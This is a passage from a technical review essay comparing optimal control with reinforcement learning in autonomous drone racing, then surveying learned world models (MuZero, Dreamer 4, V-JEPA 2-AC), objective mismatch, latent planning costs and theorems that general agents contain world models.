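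A test of the objective's effect used the same learning algorithm to train two policies, one on the tracking cost and the other on gate progress. Both did well on the nominal model. On the realistic model, the tracking policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate and had low lap times.

| Optimiser | Tracking cost, realistic model | Gate progress, realistic model |
|---|---|---|
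| Model predictive control | Failed | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | Failed | Passed every gate |

The value functions help explain the difference. Song and colleagues moved a simulated drone around in front of the third gate and plotted the value of each position. Under the tracking cost, the value is highest where the drone is scheduled to be at that instant and falls with distance from that point, even where the drone would be safe. A late drone is therefore steered towards its scheduled position, and the shortest way there may cut a corner or hit a gate. Under gate progress, the value is high along good routes and low near the gate's edges, so a late drone can fly on from where it is.

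Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning outperformed optimal control because it had a better objective, not because it was better at optimising. Their tests support this, but the better objective was not the one closer to lap time. The tracking reference came from solving the minimum-time problem, and on the nominal model the gate-progress policy was about 0.2 seconds slower. Gate progress did better because the fastest trajectory for one fixed model works poorly for a drone that behaves differently. Its pull towards the centre of each gate probably helped too, since it leaves room for error while adding only a little time.

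The table has an empty cell because Song and colleagues had no controller that optimised gate progress. Conventional solvers for predictive control follow the slope of a smooth cost, and gate progress jumps when the target switches to the next gate. If only a learner can use the better objective, then the method accounts for part of the advantage. Learning's main strength is also optimising over a long horizon, which could help little in the tracking test because the reference already contained the long-range planning.

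Domain randomisation also complicates the comparison. It means training a policy in many slightly different simulations, here with different drag and thrust, so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact model. Both policies in the objective test trained without it, so training for gate progress can produce a policy that still works when the model changes, even without randomisation. But the policy for the real drone trained with it, while the controllers planned with a single fixed model. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the real-world result came from the objective and how much from the randomisation.

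### A stronger contouring controller

The result also depends on how good the controllers were. In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) improved contouring control and tested it on the same track. The older version included the gates in its objective by raising the penalty for leaving the path near each one. This made the controller trade safety against speed around the whole track, and it required 18 hand-chosen parameters for seven gates.

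MPCC++ instead confines the drone to a virtual tunnel that narrows at each gate and widens in between. Because the tunnel keeps the drone safe, the penalty for leaving the path can be small, and the drone can cut through the corners of gates. Krinner and colleagues also used flight data to correct the model's aerodynamics. They tuned the controller's eight parameters with a program that flew three simulated laps with each setting and scored the setting by average lap time plus a penalty for steps at which the solver failed.

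| Controller on the real drone | Average lap time | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Older contouring control, tuned by program | 5.67 s | 59.3% |
| MPCC++, nominal physics | 5.41 s | 100% |
| MPCC++, corrected physics | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Song and colleagues' learned policy | 5.35 s | 85% |

MPCC++ almost matched the learned policy's speed and never crashed, but Krinner and colleagues flew only ten episodes of three laps each. A drone with an 85% chance of completing each episode would complete all ten about one time in five.

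These results are evidence against the idea that optimal control can't compete at the drone's limit, though they fit the claim about objectives rather well. MPCC++ still minimises a surrogate cost in flight, but the tuning program chose the weights of that cost by lap time. The performance measure therefore entered the design through the tuning, which an expert had previously done by hand.

Researchers often tune a learned policy more thoroughly than the controller they compare it with. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Leveling the Playing Field*, using a simpler task in which a quadrotor with a fixed arm follows a moving target. Earlier studies had typically trained the policy on the exact task and objective, while the conventional controller kept settings chosen by hand for hovering. Many also gave the controller no information about the upcoming trajectory. When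 Kunapuli and colleagues gave both sides the same objective, data and information, most of the gap disappeared. The learned policy recovered faster from disturbances, and the conventional controller settled more accurately. Their controller was a simple feedback law rather than predictive control, so the result doesn't directly correct the racing figures, but it is a good reason to distrust a comparison with an untuned baseline.

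### What planning in flight offers

A predictive controller can stay within explicit limits. Krinner and colleagues prove that the controller always has a permitted plan if the tunnel is a hard constraint and each plan ends on a loop the drone can fly forever. The proof applies only to the model of the drone. On the real drone, they replaced the constraint with a steep penalty, as is usual, because a gust or a small model error could push the drone just outside the tunnel.

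The operator can also use the tunnel to trade speed for safety, starting with a narrow one and widening it gradually without retuning anything else. More generally, *TACO* (2025) points out that engineers can adapt such controllers to a new task by changing a few cost weights, although performance often depends on choosing those weights carefully. Learned racing policies need retraining for a new reward, and Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) note in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* that they also tend to overfit to the track they trained on.

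Engineers can also inspect a predictive controller's plan. At every step, MPCC++ predicts the drone's path for the next 0.8 seconds, and an engineer can check whether that path clears the gate. The learned policy outputs only four numbers for the current instant, so there is no plan to inspect if the drone flies badly.

A basic predictive controller needs no training, but tuning MPCC++ took 600 simulated episodes. This took much longer than training the learned policy because the solver can't run many simulations at once on a graphics processor. MPCC++ also needs the gates' exact positions, a line through their centres and enough computing power to solve an optimisation problem a hundred times a second. Krinner and colleagues ran it on a desktop computer that sent commands to the drone by radio.

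### Putting gate progress into a predictive controller

Zhao and colleagues tested the combination missing from the 2023 comparison, using model predictive path integral control. The controller makes thousands of random variations of its previous plan and simulates each one. A variation with cost J gets a weight proportional to e^(−J/λ), and the new plan is the weighted average of all the variations. A small λ gives nearly all the weight to the lowest-cost variations. Because the controller only has to compute each cost, not its gradient, the cost function can be discontinuous.

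Gate progress had to be modified to work over a short horizon. When most of the predicted steps lay beyond the current gate, the objective could pull the drone off course toward the next gate before it had passed the current one. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for straying from a gate while close to it. They also had to keep the planned time of passing the gate from changing between one plan and the next.

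They then compared gate progress with contouring. The table gives total flight times in seconds.

| Track | Gate progress, sampling | Contouring, sampling | Contouring, conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, simulated | 7.47 | 7.14 | 7.65 |
| Figure of eight, simulated | 11.16 | 10.26 | 12.03 |
| Split-S, simulated | 17.16 | 17.43 | 17.10 |
| Small circle, real drone | 6.56 | 7.13 | 5.84 |

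Gate progress is competitive here but not clearly superior. With the same sampling method, it beat contouring on two of the four tracks. On the real drone, contouring with a conventional solver produced the fastest flight, partly because the onboard computer could handle only 2,048 variations instead of 8,192. The simulated tests used the controller's own model, so they are weak evidence of how well gate progress handles a changed model, which was where it had stood out in 2023. The real flights involved a changed model, but on an easy track where contouring also succeeded.

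Other groups let the controller learn from experience. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) uses data from earlier laps to improve the next one, so the path tightens around the gates and the lap time falls. In *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023) put a predictive controller inside the policy and train the whole system by reinforcement learning. The controller optimises the drone's actions over the next few moments, and a learned value function guides it over longer periods. They flew the result on a real drone and found it coped better with unfamiliar situations than a purely learned policy.

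Training such a system is slow because every update requires solving many optimisation problems and calculating how each solution would change with the cost function. In *CA-AC-MPC*, Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026) moved this work to a graphics processor, which cut training and running time considerably. The controller reached state-of-the-art lap times in simulation.

### Races against people and other machines

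Autonomous racing drones have become much faster in a decade. At the first race of one academic series, in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 metres per second. In June 2022 Song and colleagues raced their policy against three professional pilots, two of them international champions, who had a week to practise on the track. The policy flew the fastest laps and was more consistent than the pilots. It also reacted faster than a person can, and the hall's cameras gave it an almost perfect measurement of its position.

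A race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed the second advantage. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera and motion sensors, and banned outside tracking. Each run was two laps through 11 gates. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. Its fastest run took 16.56 seconds. It reached 100 km/h and beat three human world champions in successive knockout rounds. Its policy is a network with three layers of 64 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. The network sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, without the low-level controller that Song and colleagues kept.

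To balance speed against safety, the Delft team trained several policies with different rewards and amounts of randomisation. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights, while the faster ones were riskier. The team could therefore choose a policy to suit each race, much as Krinner and colleagues could choose a tunnel width, but every new setting required more training.

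Delft won three of the four events and came third in the one where four drones flew at once. The system was built to fly an empty track quickly, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute the third place to its lack of collision avoidance.

The competition didn't compare learning with optimal control under equal conditions, because teams also differed in how they processed images and estimated position. A drone that misjudges where it is will crash under any controller. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* reports on a similar race in 2026 that drew thousands of teams, again with identical drones, one camera and no human pilots.

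### Lookahead plus an estimate of the rest

Predictive control and reinforcement learning both approximate dynamic programming. If a controller knew the lowest possible total cost from every state, written J*(s), one step of lookahead would be enough. Computing J* exactly is out of the question for a drone. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes controllers that replace it with an approximation J̃ and choose the action a that

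minimises c(s, a) + γ J̃(f(s, a)).

A controller can also look several steps ahead before applying J̃, as model predictive control usually does. Bertsekas divides the work into off-line training, which produces J̃, and on-line play, which does the minimising. The names come from game programs. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, trains a network to evaluate positions and then searches many moves ahead during a game. Its training also produces a network that can pick a move instantly, but that network's errors are too large for it to be used alone, and the search corrects many of them.

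A small example shows how much one step of lookahead can correct for errors in a cost estimate. Suppose an action a moves the state from s to s + a, each step costs s² + a², and there is no discount. The lowest possible total cost is about 1.618s². If the designer estimates this cost as J̃ = 3s², which is 85% too high, the controller chooses a = −0.75s at each step. Its actual total cost is 1.667s², 3% above the lowest possible. With J̃ = 2s², which is 24% too high, the actual cost is 0.4% above the lowest possible. With J̃ = 0, the controller always chooses a = 0, so the state never moves toward zero and the total cost is infinite for any nonzero starting state.

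Bertsekas explains this by showing that the minimisation amounts to one step of Newton's method, which the calculator's square-root program also used, for solving the equation that J* satisfies. Near the solution, a step removes most of the error, and it removes a larger share the closer it starts, so a rough J̃ can be enough. A step that starts too far away may fail, as it does here with J̃ = 0.

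The racing systems differ in how much they compute before the flight and how much during it. Trajectory tracking takes hours of planning beforehand, then plans a short way ahead in flight. The learned policies are trained entirely beforehand and have no lookahead in flight to correct their errors. Bertsekas's account suggests that lookahead would help them fly better, but it takes time to compute. On one small onboard computer, Zhao and colleagues needed 3 to 7 milliseconds to compute each plan, while Delft's network issues a command every 2 milliseconds on a much simpler processor. Romero and colleagues' combined system includes lookahead despite the extra computation.

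Reiter and colleagues classify ways of combining the two methods by the role of predictive control. It can act as an expert that a network learns to imitate, so that the flight computer has little to compute. It can be part of the policy, as in Romero and colleagues' system. It can also calculate the value of a state for use in training. Vernade and colleagues instead divide the work by level. In their simulated running robot, reinforcement learning determines how the robot should move, and an adaptive controller makes the joints follow that motion even when the robot's mechanics change.

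Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, add classical planning as the top layer. In their simulated care robot, a planner decides the order of tasks such as fetching medication, and predictive control moves the robot, with learning at both levels. They argue that learning alone can't guarantee safety, because a statistical model may fail in rare cases that its data barely cover. That is a fair objection to using a purely learned policy near a frail person. But a guarantee from predictive control depends on how accurately it models the robot and the room, and Krinner and colleagues had to soften their guarantee before they could fly their drone.

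## Agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it

The racing controllers predicted a drone's flight with equations that engineers had written. Nobody has such equations for a video game seen only as pixels, or for a robot arm viewing a cluttered table through one camera. In such cases an agent can learn a world model from data and, much like the racing controllers, choose among actions by predicting where each one leads.

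A learned model may also serve more than one task. Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that once an agent has learned how the world responds to its actions, a designer can change the goal or the reward without relearning those dynamics. Whether this works in practice depends on what the designers trained the model to predict. DeepMind's MuZero predicts only what helps it earn one particular reward, while Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC has no reward and takes its goal as an image.

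### MuZero predicts only what its search needs

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess and Go, so its search could work out exactly which position each move led to. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe MuZero, a successor that learns without the rules. Its objective is a reward, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss in board games, and the points scored in Atari games.

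MuZero's model has three parts, all of them neural networks:

s⁰ = h(recent observations)
(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The encoder h turns the board or screen into a hidden state, an array of numbers. The transition function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and estimates its value v and a policy p, which assigns a probability to each action.

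Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search over these predictions. The search starts at s⁰ and follows a path of imagined moves, favouring moves to which the policy gives a high probability, that have scored well so far or that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches an unexplored move, it applies g and f once, adds the new hidden state to the tree, and updates the average score of every move on the path. Suppose a path has two moves with predicted rewards of 0 and 1, and the last state has a predicted value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the path scores 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.95. MuZero follows 800 such paths per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then picks a move with a probability proportional to how often the search visited it.

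The search uses only predicted rewards. In training, the program takes a recorded position, feeds the next five real actions through g, and compares the predicted rewards with the actual rewards and the predicted policies with the visit counts from the search. It compares the predicted values with the final result in board games, and in Atari with the points from the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. The training objective is the sum of these errors plus a small penalty on large network weights.

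That sum does not require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. If the clouds in a game's background never affect the score, the model can leave them out. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent, meaning that a sequence of actions earns the same total reward in the model as in the real game.

MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, although its networks did less computation per position. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, on a scale where random play scores 0. It beat R2D2, the best earlier learner, which had no model, on 42 of the games. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with a model-free one and tested it on Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

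MuZero's learned model seems to have been better for Go than for Atari. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches used in training. In Atari, more search helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate. MuZero still did well in Atari with a single simulation, which means following the policy without looking ahead, so the policy had apparently learned most of what the search could find by the end of training.

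Training a MuZero model on one reward makes the model efficient, but its hidden states may lack details that matter only under a different reward. A designer who changes the reward therefore can't count on reusing the model.

### A policy trained in an imagined Minecraft

DeepMind's Dreamer programs learn to predict much more of what the agent sees, and then practise inside the learned model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which learned mostly from reconstructing its observations rather than from rewards. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a specially designed sequence of lessons. To find a diamond, players gather wood, make better and better tools and dig for ore, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

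That version learned by playing. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave Dreamer 4 the harder problem of learning only from recordings, as a robot might have to if its early mistakes were dangerous. They trained it in three phases.

1. The world model learns to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded play. Most of its knowledge comes from the images alone. When the researchers supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours, the model's predictions gained 85% as much accuracy, on one measure, as they did with all the actions.
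2. The program learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards. The researchers defined 20 tasks and used events logged in the recordings to mark when a player completed one, which counted as a reward of 1.
3. The policy practises in the model. It starts from a recorded moment and chooses actions, while the world model generates what follows and the reward model scores it. The trainer makes an action more likely if it led to more than the expected value and less likely if it led to less. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitated the players, much as DeepSeek penalised drift from its reference model.

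The policy therefore learns from predicted rewards in predicted scenes, and it could learn to exploit errors in either. As a precaution, Hafner and colleagues didn't let the world model's predictions depend on the current task, because a model that had the task as an input might predict success whatever the agent did. They also trained the world model on ordinary stretches of play, without the extra clips of successful play they used for the policy, which would have made its predictions too optimistic.

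The discount factor was 0.997, so a reward 231 actions away, or about 12 seconds of play, counts half as much as an immediate one. At that rate a diamond 24,000 actions away is worth practically nothing. The agent can reach the diamond only because the researchers did the long-range planning. They split the job into shorter tasks and, during the test, gave the agent a fixed sequence of prompts leading from one task to the next.

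In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The best imitation baseline, which started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. None of the other agents trained only on recordings found a diamond. Practice in imagination helped most with the hardest items and also made the agent faster.

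Hafner and colleagues tested the world model separately by having a person play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures that the player had not built. Dreamer 4's model still keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change. The agent simulates future steps only during training. In the real game it runs the trained policy, while MuZero searches before every move.

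### An image as the goal

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) introduces V-JEPA 2-AC, which uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) and has neither a reward nor a reward model. An encoder turns each image into a large array of numbers, called its representation, and a predictor estimates the representation of a hidden or future image. A program that predicts pixels has to predict even details nobody could foresee, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, whereas a representation can omit them.

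Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the program predict the representation of the missing parts. Those videos contain no record of anyone's actions, so the researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a table-top robot arm that people had operated by remote control. An action is the change in the position, angle and grip of the robot's hand between two frames a quarter of a second apart. The recordings included failures, and the researchers used no labels for the task or for whether it had succeeded.

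To give the robot a task, a user supplies an image of the finished result. Let z be the representation of what the camera sees now, s the position of the hand and z_g the representation of the goal image. The robot looks for the actions that minimise

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

where P is the predicted representation after T actions and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two arrays. Assran and colleagues call E an energy. It works as a cost on the last predicted state, and it plays the same role as the grid distance did for the parcel robot.

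The robot minimises the energy with the cross-entropy method. It draws action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, predicts where each one leads, and keeps those with the lowest energy. It then moves and narrows the distribution to fit them and draws again. After several rounds it takes the centre of the distribution as its plan, carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

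A goal image includes everything in view, whereas a goal written as a formula leaves out most of the world. If the owner only wants a cup moved, the image also shows the arm in some position, and the energy counts any difference from that position. Comparing raw pixels would make this much worse because, as *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) notes, large objects such as the arm dominate the comparison. A learned representation reduces the problem but doesn't let the owner specify that only the cup matters. The image also omits anything that isn't visible, such as the cup's weight.

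### Trials on two robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Their main baseline was Octo, which learns to imitate recorded robot movements and can also take an image as its goal. Its developers had trained it on more than a million recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on the whole collection from which they had taken their own 62 hours. The table shows average success rates over ten trials in each laboratory.

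| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Each task had 20 trials, which is enough to trust the large gaps but not the exact percentages. For example, the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though placing a cup requires grasping it first.

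The V-JEPA 2 paper also compares V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a model that generates video, using the same kind of search in one of the laboratories. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never placed either. Both succeeded in 20% of trials at grasping a box. A full pick-and-place attempt takes 18 actions, which requires about 5 minutes of planning for V-JEPA 2-AC and over an hour for Cosmos. Both are very slow compared with a racing drone, which chooses an action in a few milliseconds.

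In this comparison the robot planned only one action ahead, which works when every useful action makes the scene look more like the goal. It works less well when the robot has to fetch a cup first, because moving an empty hand towards the cup may not make the scene look more like the final image. Assran and colleagues therefore supplied two intermediate images, one of the hand gripping the object and one of the object near its destination. The robot worked towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final image for 4. The intermediate images serve the same purpose as the landmarks LAMA finds automatically, but a person chose them and the number of steps for each image.

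Planning further ahead would reduce the need for such help, but prediction errors build up with every step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The predictions also depend on the camera's position, because the program has to infer from the image which way the hand will move, often without seeing the robot's base. The researchers manually tried several positions before finding one that worked. In one example, the energy was lowest for a movement about half as long as the correct one. Planning again after each action helps correct such errors.

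### Accurate predictions and poor actions

Designers usually train a world model to predict accurately and hope that accurate predictions lead to good actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem with this approach in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximises the probability that the model assigns to recorded transitions, while the controller maximises reward, and improving either one does not necessarily improve the other.

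They demonstrated this on a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced. They took a trained model that earned an average reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on recorded data improved slightly. The altered model led to almost the same plans as before except at one moment, when a small error changed the outcome. An error like that barely affects accuracy averaged over thousands of transitions.

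Lambert and colleagues created this model on purpose, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. They also trained 1,000 models of the cart and 2,400 of the simulated running robot Half-Cheetah. Better prediction on data from expert runs went with higher reward, but the relationship largely disappeared on data from the whole range of possible states.

Theory does guarantee that a perfect model is good enough. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound on the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in the world. If the policy is the one that collected the data, the gap is at most

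√2 · γ · R · √ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward per step and ε measures the model's average error. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total return can't exceed 100. For the bound to guarantee a gap of 10 or less, ε has to be below about 0.0000005. A model with a larger error may still work well, but the theory no longer promises it. The policy that the agent ends up with also differs from the one that collected the data, which adds a second term.

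Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on the problem and sorted the remedies into four groups. Some methods reweight the data to correct for differences between the model and the world, or between old and new policies. Others derive the training of both the model and the policy from a single probabilistic inference problem. A third group makes the planner differentiable, so that the model can be trained directly on errors in the final result. The fourth and most common approach is value equivalence, which MuZero uses. It removes much of the mismatch by training the model on rewards and values, but it requires a reward.

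Lambert and colleagues' remedy was to give more weight to transitions near the best trajectory. This improved control of the cart when there was little data. However, it required knowing the best trajectory in advance, and they acknowledge that a designer usually doesn't know it.

### When a short distance misleads

When a planner's goal is an image, its cost function can be wrong even if its predictions are right. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, separated these two sources of error in a simple test called TwoRoom, where a dot has to reach a target and may have to pass through a doorway in a dividing wall. Singh used a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a small JEPA model from 2026 whose cost function is the squared distance between representations.

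The model's predictions were good. The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing would move. The cost function was much worse, with a correlation of only 0.43 with the true distance to the target. The cost stopped rising at about 80 units from the target and fell beyond about 120, so moving a distant dot further away could lower it.

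Singh then replaced the cost function with learned ones. One network read the dot's position from the representation, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true distance. Another, which had only learned to estimate how many video frames separate two images, had a lower correlation of 0.82 but produced better plans. It assigned a 24% higher cost to crossing the dividing wall, while the original function assigned a 4% lower one. The time between frames reflects the detour through the doorway. Straight-line distance ignores such detours, as did the parcel robot's grid distance.

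Two other studies of such planners identify much the same problem. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* proposes measuring distance along paths that pass only through representations that real scenes produce. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) builds on the observation that the raw distance is often reliable close to the goal. It leaves the encoder and the world model unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the representations. In a maze-like test, the adjusted distance closely matched the real walking distance, even after the researchers moved the wall and the doorway.

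*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) attributes the difficulty to researchers writing the planning cost by hand after training, which it reports they have done for every JEPA world model deployed so far. It proposes a model whose training objective is also its planning cost.

Two images may also be a short distance apart even though the objects in them differ physically. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) had V-JEPA 2-AC plan how an arm should push a freestanding wall, then ran the plans in a physics simulator. The plans moved the arm in a plausible direction, but they did not adapt reliably when the researchers changed the wall's material to concrete. The system compares images, and two walls can look alike but need very different forces. The paper gives a few examples but no success rates, so it does not show how common the problem is.

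### Two remedies and their results

When a planner's objective is flawed, searching harder can make its plans worse. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example from Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Under LeWorldModel, an expert's actions had an objective value of 4.75, where lower is better. The cross-entropy method found actions with a value of 4.40, but these moved steadily further from the expert's, and the largest was 2.3 times as large as any the expert used. Search tends to find actions that the model wrongly predicts will succeed, because they score well on the objective.

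Their planner, LEAP, keeps LeWorldModel unchanged and adds a second check. A small network, trained on recorded examples, converts each predicted representation into physical quantities such as positions. LEAP minimises

‖ẑ − z_g‖² + 10 · D,

where ẑ is the last predicted representation and D is the average squared difference between the decoded quantities and their goal values over the last two predicted steps. A plan scores well only if both measures agree that it ends near the goal. LEAP also replaces random sampling with a method that follows the slope of the cost, and starts from a guess by a network trained on expert actions.

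Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, changed the training and kept the plain distance as the cost. Their model must predict the next representation, and consecutive representations must contain enough information to recover both the measured physical state and the action taken between them. The table shows each method's success rates on the same four tasks, next to the LeWorldModel results that the method's developers used for comparison.

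| Task | LeWorldModel, run by Pham and Bera | LEAP | LeWorldModel, published result | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 88% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Move a cube with an arm | 62% | 100% | 74% | 87% |
| Reach with a jointed arm | 75% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| Cross between two rooms | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Mean | 77.5% | 94.8% | 85.8% | 92.5% |

LEAP gained 17.3 points and added only 0.08 seconds to the 1.2 seconds of planning per trial. But the two measurements of LeWorldModel differ by more than 8 points on average, so the table can't show which remedy is better.

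Most of LEAP's gain came from its search and starting guess rather than its new cost function. In a separate test with 50 trials per task, LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method averaged 77.0% success. LEAP's search and starting guess, with the original cost function, raised this to 91.0%, and adding the physical check raised it to 96.5%. The check alone, without the distance between representations, reached 52.0%. With a weight of 1 or 3 instead of 10, success on the reaching task fell to 68%, below the 86% without the check. Pham and Bera chose the weight in this smaller test and kept it fixed for the main one.

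Liu and colleagues' comparison better isolates the effect of the physical measurements. Their model averaged 81.3% with the action requirement alone and 92.5% when the measured state was added, with gains on all four tasks.

Both remedies use information that a camera alone doesn't provide. LEAP needs the goal as numbers as well as an image, and Liu and colleagues' method needs physical measurements during training, though not afterwards. Simulators supply both directly. In a home, someone would have to install sensors or estimate positions from images, which would make giving the robot a photograph of the goal less convenient.

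### Whether a capable agent must have a model

These planners show that a good predictive model isn't enough to make an agent capable. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must nonetheless have learned a model of its environment, even if it was trained without an explicit one. The paper also proves that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can recover that model.

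The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees the state completely, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, which lets it repeat an experiment any number of times.

The agent is a policy that takes a goal as input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences, and each step requires some condition to hold now, next or eventually. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability possible.

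The proof uses either-or goals to recover the agent's model. Suppose a robot has a faulty button that works 70% of the time. Its goal is to press the button 50 times and either step left first and have the button work at most k times, or step right first and have it work more than k times. The first step shows which outcome the robot's policy treats as more likely. A perfect robot steps right for every k up to 34 and left from 35 onwards, so the switch at 35 gives the probability, 35/50 = 0.7. By repeating this for every action in every state, an observer can reconstruct the whole model from the robot's choices.

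If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table gives this bound for an agent with δ = 0.1.

| Longest goal, n | Bound for P = 0.5 | Bound for P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.074 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.033 | 0.0066 |

An agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. This holds even for unreliable agents. With δ = 0.9 and n = 500, the error bound for P = 0.5 is 0.10. For rare events, the bound can be too loose to be useful, even when the event is as important as a fall down a staircase. At n = 50, a transition that happens 1% of the time has a bound of 0.021, which is larger than its probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about it.

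Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent can act perfectly without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is best, and many different sets of probabilities make the same action best.

They tested the recovery method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the average error was low and still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) later proved a version of the theorem that requires good performance only on average. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent isn't competent at the relevant goals, its behaviour can fit a wrong model as well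 as the correct one, and no method that uses only the policy can rule out the wrong model.

The theorem applies less widely to the systems described above than its title suggests. It doesn't apply to MuZero, which is trained to maximise one reward and doesn't take a range of goals. The original proof also excludes environments that the agent can only partly see, such as Minecraft and the robot's table. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such environments and to policies that choose at random, but with a weaker conclusion. For instance, if every state looks the same to the agent, its best behaviour doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from that behaviour. The paper also notes that the goals in the original proof test whether an agent can judge which event is more likely,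 not whether it can find its way around.

As Richens and colleagues stress, the theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. It does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is right about what a finished agent must contain, but designers can still train one without building in a model. Objective mismatch gives them a reason to do so, because they then don't have to choose a separate training objective for the model, though the agent still has to learn as much about the world.

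A recovered model could make a trained agent easier to reuse. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Richens and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that learn values for a rich enough set of rewards, and gives a method for extracting the model from those values. In one experiment, the agent controlled a jointed arm and had trained only on goals about the arm's position. A new policy, trained for velocity goals entirely inside the extracted model, was close to optimal.

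## Scoring a program that has limited time to think

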